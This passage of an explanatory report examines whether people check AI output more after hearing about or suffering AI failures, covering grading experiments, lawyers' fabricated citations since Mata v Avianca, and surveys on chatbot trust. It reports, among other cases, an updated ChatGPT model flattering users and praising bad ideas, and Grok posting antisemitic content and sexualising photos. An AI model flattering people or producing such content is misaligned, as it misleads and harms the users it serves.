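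A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points from the fair score. When the 5 was too low, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair score if they thought the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too high, the average distance was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, and the label made no significant difference.

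On a scale from −5 to +5, these teachers' willingness to let AI grade students averaged −1.0, and their rating of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.3. Despite these doubts, they corrected a harsh mark less when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. Three in four of the written comments that expressed reservations were about moral blind spots, such as an AI system's inability to take account of a student's illness or home life. That worry gives a teacher no particular reason to recount the right answers, which may partly explain why they corrected the AI less.

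Goulas and colleagues instead propose that a strict AI seems competent and accountable, which makes teachers reluctant to overrule it. This is hard to accept as it stands, because teachers in their study rated the AI as less able than the human grader whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The extra deference was clearest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, although the researchers advise caution about comparing these subgroups.

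The experiment weakens the idea that checkable answers are enough. Teachers could find the correct score by counting the ticks, but on average they removed only about half of the error in a harsh mark, regardless of who had supposedly given it. The teachers had not read a warning or seen the AI fail just beforehand, though, so the result concerns their existing attitudes rather than the effect of a fresh report.

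### What a direct comparison would need

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to suffer an AI failure, to hear about the same failure, or to do neither. Spearing and colleagues, publishing in June 2025, knew of no study that had used direct experience of AI mistakes to inoculate people against AI-generated misinformation, and they suggested running one.

Research has partly tested this comparison. Vicente and Matute describe a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which participants learned about an AI's limitations and likely sources of error, and read that they could overrule it. They still followed its wrong recommendations. Participants who had formed a bad first impression of the AI were more reluctant to take its advice. This is consistent with the Berlin results. In both cases, though, the people who only heard about failures got a general warning, while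 the others saw a specific mistake, so a vivid account of that same mistake might have worked just as well.

A fair test would give the same information to people who suffer a failure and people who only hear about it. Suppose people use a chatbot to plan trips in a game with real money at stake. One person follows a wrong answer about refunds, loses two dollars and then sees the correct rule. A second person reads exactly what happened to the first, including the question, wrong answer, loss and rule. A third gets only right answers and reads nothing. All three should use the chatbot for the same length of time, because otherwise the first person would also differ from the others in how many good answers they had seen.

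It would help to add a fourth group that reads the account and also loses two dollars through bad luck. If this group became as careful as the people who lost money because of the chatbot, the unpleasantness of losing money would explain the caution. If it did not, it would matter that the chatbot caused the loss.

The researchers would also have to make sure that people notice the failure. Everyone who reads the account learns that an error occurred, but some of those who get a wrong answer won't realise it. Leaving them out of the analysis would bias the comparison, because the people who remain would be more attentive. Showing all players the result of each decision, as in the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, would solve this, but it would also make the failure more obvious than most chatbot errors are.

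Pilot courses in medical schools already combine instruction about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked with a chatbot. Such a course can't show whether the lecture or the practice caused any change in how carefully students rely on AI.

The groups would need to be larger than those in most of these experiments. If suffering a failure improved people's decisions by 0.25 standard deviations more than reading about it, researchers would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 1,000 per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size, still fewer in total than Maertens and colleagues recruited for their prebunking experiments.

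## Did lawyers check more after fabricated citations made the news?

Courts offer a test outside the laboratory of how people respond to AI failures they only hear about. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and news outlets far beyond the legal press covered the story. The mistake was specific and embarrassing, and a lawyer can usually avoid it by looking up each case before filing. If hearing about a failure makes people check, lawyers should have checked their citations more after this case.

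When the story broke, the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against similar mistakes. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

### The case that made the news

According to the court's *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim. Mata's lawyers had only a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for cases in his favour. The brief they filed cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations from them.

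Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations. Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* quotes the judge's finding that Mata's lawyers "did not begin to dribble out the truth until May 25", after the court had threatened one of them with sanctions.

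On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith and punished them partly for refusing to admit the error. The rule he applied limits a fine to what is enough to deter the same lawyers and "others similarly situated", so the court meant other lawyers to learn from this one.

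### More than 2,300 cases

Many lawyers did not check more after fabricated citations made the news. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a database of court decisions from around the world about AI-fabricated material. It had 206 cases by July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most come from the United States, where court records are easier to search. A separate British tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

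Lawyers are responsible for a minority of the American cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on October 12, 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally lists a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. Some of those courts only gave a warning, so not every entry is a punishment. In a few entries, nobody confirmed that AI was used.

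The database also misses every fabrication that no court noticed. *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce case in which a judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, apparently with AI-generated citations. An appeals court later vacated the order, but it would probably have stood if nobody had appealed. Charlotin told NPR there were probably "many, many, many more" cases than the database contains.

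More importantly for judging whether publicity works, the database can't include invented cases that lawyers caught before filing. If a lawyer read about Mata, checked a draft and deleted an invented case, the database would have no record of it. We therefore can't tell from its two thousand failures whether a hundred lawyers did this or a hundred thousand.

The figures for 2023 and 2024 may also be too low, because Charlotin had to find those cases afterwards. But court decisions stay searchable for years, so missed cases probably don't explain most of the jump from 14 cases to 207.

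### Corrections with new mistakes in them

Some lawyers who had just been caught citing invented cases, and had felt the consequences first-hand, did it again in the document meant to correct the error. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA), describes a mortgage appeal in which the opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. When the other side asked for sanctions, the response cited more fake cases. The next brief acknowledged "a serious error" but added still more, bringing the total across the papers to 23 fake citations. Masnick (2026) reported in June that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had also filed a corrected brief containing new fake cases.

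Other lawyers corrected their filings only in part. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The other side's lawyer admitted using AI without checking the results and filed a correction the next day. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a case in Oregon, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the claims those cases had supposedly supported.

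This resembles the behaviour of the Berlin students, who checked more carefully only for the kind of failure they had encountered. The motives may be different, though. The Oregon court called the incomplete correction a coverup, which would mean that whoever made it understood the error.

All of these repeats took place within a single case, sometimes within days. A more informative measure would be how often lawyers who have paid a fine in one case file fabricated citations in another a year later. The database is poorly suited to measuring this because its entries record the type of party but have no field for the lawyer's name. Lawyers who became careful after their first fine would also go unnoticed.

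### Lawyers who had reason to know

By 2026 judges had lost patience with lawyers who said they didn't know the risks of AI. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that ignorance of these risks "is no longer an excuse". The judge fined the lawyer in that case $1,000 and required a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

Some lawyers who filed fabricated citations very likely knew about the risk. freeCodeCamp reports that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an urgent brief in April 2026 with more than 40 false citations, including invented cases and misquotations. Opposing lawyers caught the errors. The firm represents OpenAI, so it had surely heard that chatbots invent cases, even if the person who drafted the brief was not thinking about it.

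Lawyers' most common excuse for fabricated citations since 2023 has been that they did not realise AI was involved, according to Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*. They often blame an assistant, but a California lawyer claimed to have mistaken Google's AI Overviews for ordinary search results. A senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in London may have made a similar mistake. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during a web search, according to a November 2026 article quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*. A lawyer who learned from Mata to be wary of ChatGPT would have had no warning in either situation.

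Tools made for lawyers can cause the same problem. Vaquill found that most US entries involving lawyers don't identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026, after a lawyer admitted using a Westlaw tool, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

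Some lawyers also tell courts that they had no time to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) lists several examples. These lawyers presumably knew that they should check, so they would have learned nothing new from another news story about invented cases.

As models improved, lawyers may have been more tempted to skip checking citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5, the kind of model available when Mata's lawyers wrote their brief, were fabricated or had the wrong case name, compared with 1.23% from the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. A lawyer checking citations would have found a bad one about every four checks with the older model and about every 81 with the newer one. Under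 the theory of learned carelessness, dozens of checks that find nothing would teach people to stop checking.

The errors may also be shifting to kinds that a quick check doesn't catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February 2026 observation by the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in a public tracker involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Because the case exists, a lawyer has to read it, not just look up its name, to find this kind of error.

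### The missing denominator

The rising count doesn't show that lawyers became less careful, because they were also using AI more. Suppose that in one year lawyers write 1,000 briefs with AI and 20 contain invented cases. Two years later they write 10,000 and 100 contain invented cases. The number of briefs with invented cases has risen fivefold, but the risk per brief has halved, from 2% to 1%.

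*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) provides the best available substitute for a count of AI-assisted briefs. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal civil complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, filed between 2019 and 2026. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The flagged share then rose every year, according to The Decoder. The total number of federal civil cases hardly changed over this period, so the share is a fair guide to growth in the number of AI-assisted complaints.

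The table lists these shares alongside Vaquill's count of US cases involving lawyers. The last column divides the case count by the share, which gives a crude index of how many lawyers courts caught for a given amount of AI use.

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer | Complaints with AI text | Cases per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 | 3.5% | 4 |
| 2025 | 207 | 10.5% | 20 |
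| 2026 | 361 by October 12 (about 460 a year) | 18.0% (early 2026) | 26 |

Between 2024 and 2026, the yearly number of fabricated-citation cases rose about thirtyfold, while AI use rose about fivefold. If the ratio of cases to use measured risk accurately, an AI-assisted filing in 2026 would be about six times as likely to get a lawyer into trouble as one in 2024, the year after Mata.

The index is too crude for that. The complaints include some that people wrote without a lawyer. Complaints mainly set out a claim, and lawyers do most of their citing in later briefs. If Shah and Levy spread their sample evenly over the years, the 2023 figure represents two complaints and the 2024 figure seven. The index rose by only about 30% between 2025 and 2026, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. The large jump came in 2025, the year Charlotin started collecting cases and the press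 began to follow the count.

Opposing lawyers also have a growing incentive to look for fabricated citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, after imposing sanctions that ended the case. Once checking the other side's brief can win a case and pay for itself, lawyers will uncover more fabrications even if the number filed doesn't rise.

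Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives a much more reassuring rate of about one documented fabrication per 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. But Clio, a legal software company, divided by all cases, including those in which nobody used AI, which may be the great majority. The rate therefore doesn't measure how careful AI users are, though it does show that the problem is rare in the courts as a whole. That fits Charlotin's own view that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

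Surveys could help, but only if they asked lawyers how many filings they had drafted with AI and how many of the citations in those filings they had looked up. The share of lawyers who use AI is not a good denominator, since one user might draft a brief with it once a year and another every day.

Even if we knew the exact rate of fabricated citations, we couldn't tell how publicity affected it, because there is no comparable group of lawyers who never heard about Mata. If the rate rose after the publicity, it might have risen even more without it. But other lawyers have repeated the mistake hundreds of times, which rules out the strong version of Willison's hope, that one famous, humiliating and well-explained failure would stop them.

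### People who never had the lesson

The 885 American cases involving people without a lawyer are weaker evidence that publicity failed to increase checking, because many of these people had probably never seen the news coverage. Liu and colleagues cite courts that found these litigants often did not know AI can invent cases. These litigants also lack subscriptions to the commercial databases lawyers use to check citations.

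More people sue without a lawyer every year, too. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.3% of federal civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. Among freely written complaints in two large categories of case, 79.4% of those that looked AI-written came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. The AI-style complaints also cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4, so these plaintiffs, most of them apparently new to court, had more citations to check.

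Some lawyers are newcomers in the same sense. A lawyer who first tried a chatbot in 2026 may have read about Mata three years earlier, when it didn't affect their work. In the prebunking experiments, most lessons faded within weeks if people didn't practise them.

### Has the count started to fall?

In 2026 the number of new cases worldwide appeared to drop for the first time. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. The drop could mean that lawyers have learned to check citations, but there are two other possible explanations.

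One possible reason for the lower recent counts is delay in finding cases. The database contained 1,633 cases in late June, according to freeCodeCamp. By November it contained 1,841 cases dated before July, so Charlotin must have added about 200 of them later. Fewer than 60 late additions would raise the third quarter's count to the second's. The fourth quarter is on pace for about 200 cases, a steep fall, but the true pace could be near 380. That estimate assumes that all 200 late additions were from the second quarter, in which case nearly half of that quarter's cases were missing when it ended, and that a similar share is missing now.

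The other explanation is better technology, to which Charlotin largely attributes the decline. A lawyer who never checks anything will file fewer fabrications if the tool produces fewer. If a brief has ten citations and each is equally likely to be bad, the chance of at least one bad citation is 94% at GPT-3.5's rate of 25%, and 12% at the best GPT-4o rate of 1.23%.

Models have not improved steadily. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong. At that rate, a ten-citation brief would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one wrong citation. Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases, which are harder to verify. These tests ended before the decline began, so they don't contradict Charlotin, but they show that the number of fabrications reaching the courts can rise or fall severalfold without any change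 in how often lawyers check.

### Rules, penalties and software

Courts added requirements of their own to the pressure of publicity. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in court filings, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Some ban AI-generated filings and others require lawyers to disclose AI use. Florida changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. Demir describes similar proposals in California and Texas. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned.

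Critics say certification rules repeat what lawyers already have to do. Clio argues that existing duties cover AI just as they cover a typist or a junior colleague. Those duties do apply, but a certification could still change behaviour more than a news story does, because lawyers have to make it just before they file, while they can still look the cases up. Busy lawyers could also certify without checking. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite judges' orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

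The largest penalties have grown. The Oregon case ended with $110,204.38 in fines and legal costs, and in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. But the median payment was $3,000, less than in Mata, among the 158 US lawyer entries in Vaquill's count that record one. Only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions.

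Several judges have justified heavier penalties by saying that lighter ones failed to deter lawyers. They may be right, but judges see only the lawyers who were not deterred. Several courts have also said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had promptly admitted their errors. That encourages honesty after an error but slightly weakens the incentive to check beforehand.

Citation-checking software addresses the complaint about time more directly. Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,300 excerpts, most from real briefs in which they had planted errors. Their best system, which let GPT-5 search legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors. It caught nonexistent cases reliably but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Judging from its overall score, roughly three in five of its warnings were false alarms, so a lawyer would still have to check each one and might eventually ignore them.

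Demir tested whether one language model could check another. The models had to choose which of several legal holdings a court had cited a case for, and sometimes the right holding was not listed. When it was missing, the six models, mostly small, cheap ones from 2026, still chose a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time. Accepting the best model's answer only when a separate model agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more questions to a person.

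These laboratory results don't show that courts receive fewer fabrications from firms that use such software. The rules, larger penalties, software and better models arrived at about the same time, so the national count can't separate their effects. Comparing Florida with states that have no similar rule would be a better test of the rule's effect, because lawyers everywhere had the same models and read the same news. If fabrications fell faster in Florida, the rule would be a plausible reason.

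## What chatbot users did after widely reported failures

Lawyers' citations of invented cases appear in public court records, but other chatbot users' mistakes seldom leave a public trace, so most of the evidence about these users comes from surveys. If widely reported failures make people more careful, surveys should show them using a chatbot less, trusting it less, or checking its answers more afterward. Surveys have measured use most often, trust less often, and checking least often.

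### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone searching in the United States. Within days, people shared screenshots of an overview that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. Google responded by showing overviews for fewer kinds of search and using fewer jokes and user posts as sources.

The AI advice to put glue on pizza became famous partly because it was so obviously wrong, which also limits what people could learn from it. People who remember it may expect the next AI error to look ridiculous too, and so miss a plausible one, such as the false 90-day rule for claiming a bereavement fare that Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt.

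The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, first asked people about AI search answers a year after the glue incident. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) is based on a survey of about 12,000 people in six countries in June and July 2025. In the previous week, 54% had seen an AI answer to one of their searches, and half of those said they trusted such answers. Without a figure from before the incident, we can't tell whether trust had fallen and recovered or had never changed.

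*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 60% said they read AI summaries at the top of search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% come across them at least sometimes. But people can see AI summaries without choosing to, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the glue story put anyone off. Some of the 30% who said they don't read the summaries may have stopped because of a bad answer, while others may never have started.

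### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they proposed, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation.

Two months before this episode, 34% of US adults told Pew they had used ChatGPT. In a Pew survey ten months after it, 44% said they used it. The earlier survey asked whether people had "ever used" ChatGPT and the later one whether they "ever use" it. The later wording should exclude people who tried it once and gave up, so the true growth was probably at least this large. In the Reuters Institute's survey, which began about five weeks after the withdrawal, the share of people who trusted ChatGPT was 12 percentage points higher than the share who distrusted it.

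A yearly survey can't detect a dip that lasts a few weeks, so some people may still have left ChatGPT or become warier of its praise. OpenAI also released new models and features during the year, which may have increased use enough to hide any decline caused by the bad publicity.

Flattery is also an unusual failure because the people it affects may enjoy it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the old one, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. These users wanted the ordinary GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update, but their complaints show that the scandal had done little to weaken their attachment to the model.

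Komissarov's student learned to ask the chatbot what is wrong with an idea. That is a better defence against this failure than opening a source link, which would not have protected anyone. Surveys about clicking on links would not measure this change in behaviour.

### Grok's two scandals

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It released a new version, Grok 4, the day after the worst posts. In a second scandal in January 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them sexual. Regulators in several countries began investigations, and X restricted the feature.

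A few weeks after the second scandal, 8% of US adults told Pew that they used Grok. Pew's earlier surveys had asked about ChatGPT but not Grok, so there is no earlier Pew figure to compare this with. Even if use had fallen, some people could have left because of the new restrictions rather than the scandal.

Many people outside the United States could not have learned from the July scandal because they had never heard of Grok. The Reuters Institute surveyed six countries and found that 20% of people recognised DeepSeek, a Chinese system. Despite frequent headlines about Grok, a smaller share recognised it in every country except the US. The survey ended only a week after the Hitler posts, so awareness may have risen later.

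These scandals also gave people little reason to check facts. Someone disgusted by the altered photographs might stop using Grok without doubting its answer about a train timetable, while another user might disapprove of the company but keep using Grok for timetables. Neither reaction shows whether people have become better at spotting wrong answers.

### A question asked before and after

Pew asked one relevant question in the same form in August 2024 and February 2026, before and after the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update and both Grok scandals. It asked how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% answered "not too much" or "none" both times.

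| US adults | Earlier survey | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 33% (August 2024) | 49% |
| Use ChatGPT | 34% (February–March 2025) | 44% |
| Have little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 59% (August 2024) | 59% |
| Expect AI's effect over 20 years to be positive | 17% (2024) | 16% |

Although the overall figure stayed at 59%, a gap opened between the parties. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on this question. By 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans. Chatbot failures alone are unlikely to explain this gap.

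The last row is only a rough comparison. The 17%, reported by The Next Web (2026), came from a question about AI's effect on the United States, while the 2026 question was about its effect on society. The wording of the chatbot use question also changed, from "ever used" in 2024 to "ever use" in 2026, but the rise from 33% to 49% is too large to result from that change.

Over this period, many more Americans began using chatbots, while their confidence in AI companies and their hopes for AI's effects hardly changed. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of confidence after the scandals, but it doesn't show how carefully people read chatbots' answers.

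### Dutch news readers in 2023

A study in the Netherlands came closer to linking publicity with changes in individuals' opinions. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same panel repeatedly during 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that Dutch news outlets published between January and October that year.

The researchers estimated how much of this coverage each person had seen by multiplying the number of days a week the person read an outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before a survey, then adding up the results for all outlets. They used a language model to classify each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, so they could test whether people who read more negative coverage later viewed ChatGPT more negatively.

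News coverage helped people find out about ChatGPT. Among people who hadn't heard of it, the study's statistical model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure to the coverage (one standard deviation above average) would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). By autumn, 88% of the participants still in the study had heard of it, up from 56% at the start of the year.

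The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. The estimated effect of negative coverage was −0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly −0.09 to 0.07). The analysis controlled for each person's previous answer, so it tested whether opinions changed rather than whether people who were already pessimistic read more negative coverage.

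On a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), the average opinion was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in spring, 3.54 in summer and 3.59 in autumn. The New York judge fined Mata's lawyers between the spring and summer surveys. These averages show no sign of a lasting turn against ChatGPT, but Dubèl and colleagues did not examine the Mata case or separate articles about errors from other negative articles.

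The study is a weak test of what happens after a scandal because the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT in Dutch coverage fell during the year. Dubèl and colleagues also estimated exposure from people's usual reading habits, so they could not tell who had read a particular article, and such errors tend to make a real effect look smaller. Most importantly, they did not ask whether people trusted ChatGPT's answers or checked them. A reader could learn from an article to look up every fact and still think ChatGPT would improve society.

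### Use has grown faster than trust

Surveys in other countries also show growing use. In the Reuters Institute's six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of people in the Institute's 2026 survey had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier. The Institute had added three countries by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

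The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 44% of chatbot users trusted the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users. Using a chatbot may increase trust, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to use them.

Concern about errors seems to keep some people from using chatbots. Of the Americans who don't use them, 45% told Pew that a major reason was not trusting them to give accurate information. Those who said this make up about 23% of all US adults. Larger shares of non-users cited lack of interest (60%) or privacy (54%) as major reasons. Pew did not ask where the distrust came from, so it could reflect a bad experience, a news story or a general dislike of AI. Some of the people who distrust chatbots may be showing algorithm aversion.

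### Programmers who trust AI less and use it more

Programmers use AI heavily, and many can test its output by running the code. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys them every year. In the table below, the figures for AI use are from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), those for favourable views and trust up to 2025 are from Tech.co's *Survey*, and those for distrust are from The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

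| Year | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | – | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | New question | 62% | New question | New question |

In Stack Overflow's survey of programmers, use of AI rose by 17 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, and distrust of it rose by 15. Tech.co suggests that programmers trust AI less as they gain experience with it. Seeing failures first-hand could well reduce their trust, but the survey doesn't follow individual programmers from year to year. Our World in Data notes that the respondents are not a random sample, since people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to take part, so the change could partly reflect who answered.

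Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) changed its question about trust in AI, which explains most, and perhaps all, of the dramatic recovery it announces. More than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, compared with about a third the year before, but the new question let people choose the circumstances in which they trust AI, and the 87% includes everyone who trusts it in any circumstances. The most common answer, chosen by 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 16% for many tasks but not important decisions. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, while 12% did not trust it for most work.

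Someone who trusts AI only when they can verify its output could reasonably have answered "distrust" in 2025 and "trust" in 2026 without changing their mind. The share of programmers with a favourable view of AI is a better measure of how much opinion changed, and it rose only from 60% to 62%.

Programmers also seem to limit AI to work they can judge. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to release, run or repair software that customers are already using. People who have learned where mistakes do the most harm would be expected to behave this way, but programmers may equally have taken the same precautions with new tools before AI existed.

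### Why distrust and use can rise together

A person can expect AI to harm society and still find a particular answer useful. Only 16% of US adults expect AI's effect on society to be positive, yet 58% of chatbot users told the Pew Research Center that chatbots make them better informed, and only 10% said chatbots make them less informed. People's worries about society may be about jobs, privacy or children, which are not reasons to doubt a particular answer, such as a recipe. Age differences also suggest that the two judgments are separate. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group in Pew's figures, with 48% expecting a negative effect on society and 14% a positive one, yet most of them use chatbots.

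People can also use a system they distrust if they check its output. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a function, or ten minutes to test one written by AI. If half of the AI's functions fail and she writes those herself, she spends an average of 40 minutes per function, with ten spent testing and 30 writing. Using the AI saves her an average of 20 minutes per function, even though she is right not to trust it. Trust could therefore fall while people use AI more and check it more.

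Some employees may have little choice but to keep using an AI tool after a bad failure that would have made a private customer leave. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but did not say how many of their employers require it. Stack Overflow found that 79% of programmers who are learning something new want to improve their AI skills, and commented that everybody is "being asked to get onboard or get left behind."

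Average trust among users can also fall without anyone changing their mind, if new users are more sceptical than existing ones. Suppose 20 people in an office use AI and 15 of them trust it. If 30 colleagues then start using it and 10 of those trust it, the share of users who trust it falls from 75% to 50%.

Whether failures protect people depends on which of these explanations applies. The programmer who tests every function is well protected, but the employee who feels obliged to use AI may distrust it and accept its output anyway. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by asking people whether they trust AI or whether they use it.

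### Who opens the links?

Survey questions about whether people click the links in AI answers come closer to measuring whether people check those answers. In 2025, the Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

Among people who had seen AI answers, 46% of those who trusted them regularly clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Half of this group trusted the answers, so about seven in ten regular clickers already trusted AI answers. Distrust evidently didn't lead many people to click. Pyae's survey of chatbot users points the same way, since it found almost no relationship between trust and double-checking.

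The Institute suggests that people may click to learn more rather than to verify, or that they may come to trust the answers after seeing that the sources support them. A third possibility is that people who distrust an overview skip it and use the ordinary search results underneath, so they neither click its links nor rely on it.

In 2026, 42% of people who use chatbots to get news said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The 2025 figure for AI search answers was 33%, but the difference is not evidence that checking increased, because people who get news from chatbots are a small group with an unusually strong interest in news, and the two surveys covered different countries.

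Respondents to the 2026 survey also gave their reasons for clicking. Chatbot users most often said they wanted more detail (51%), but they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about the source. At least some of these clicks are therefore attempts to check the information. It is not known how many such clicks people made before and after a particular failure, and people may not remember accurately how often they click.

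In 2026, 16% of programmers surveyed said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the source of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before. Programmers may have become careless, found better ways to check, or needed to check less because the tools had improved. Stack Overflow also reports that 93% consider it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, but that figure doesn't measure how often they open them.

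*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) suggests that whether people check a chatbot's answers depends heavily on the person. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the greatest variety of plants after Brazil, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

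Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing opinions of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, than on the answer itself. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Reuters Institute's finding that people who trust AI answers click more, because the survey would also count people who clicked a link to read further without doubting the answer.

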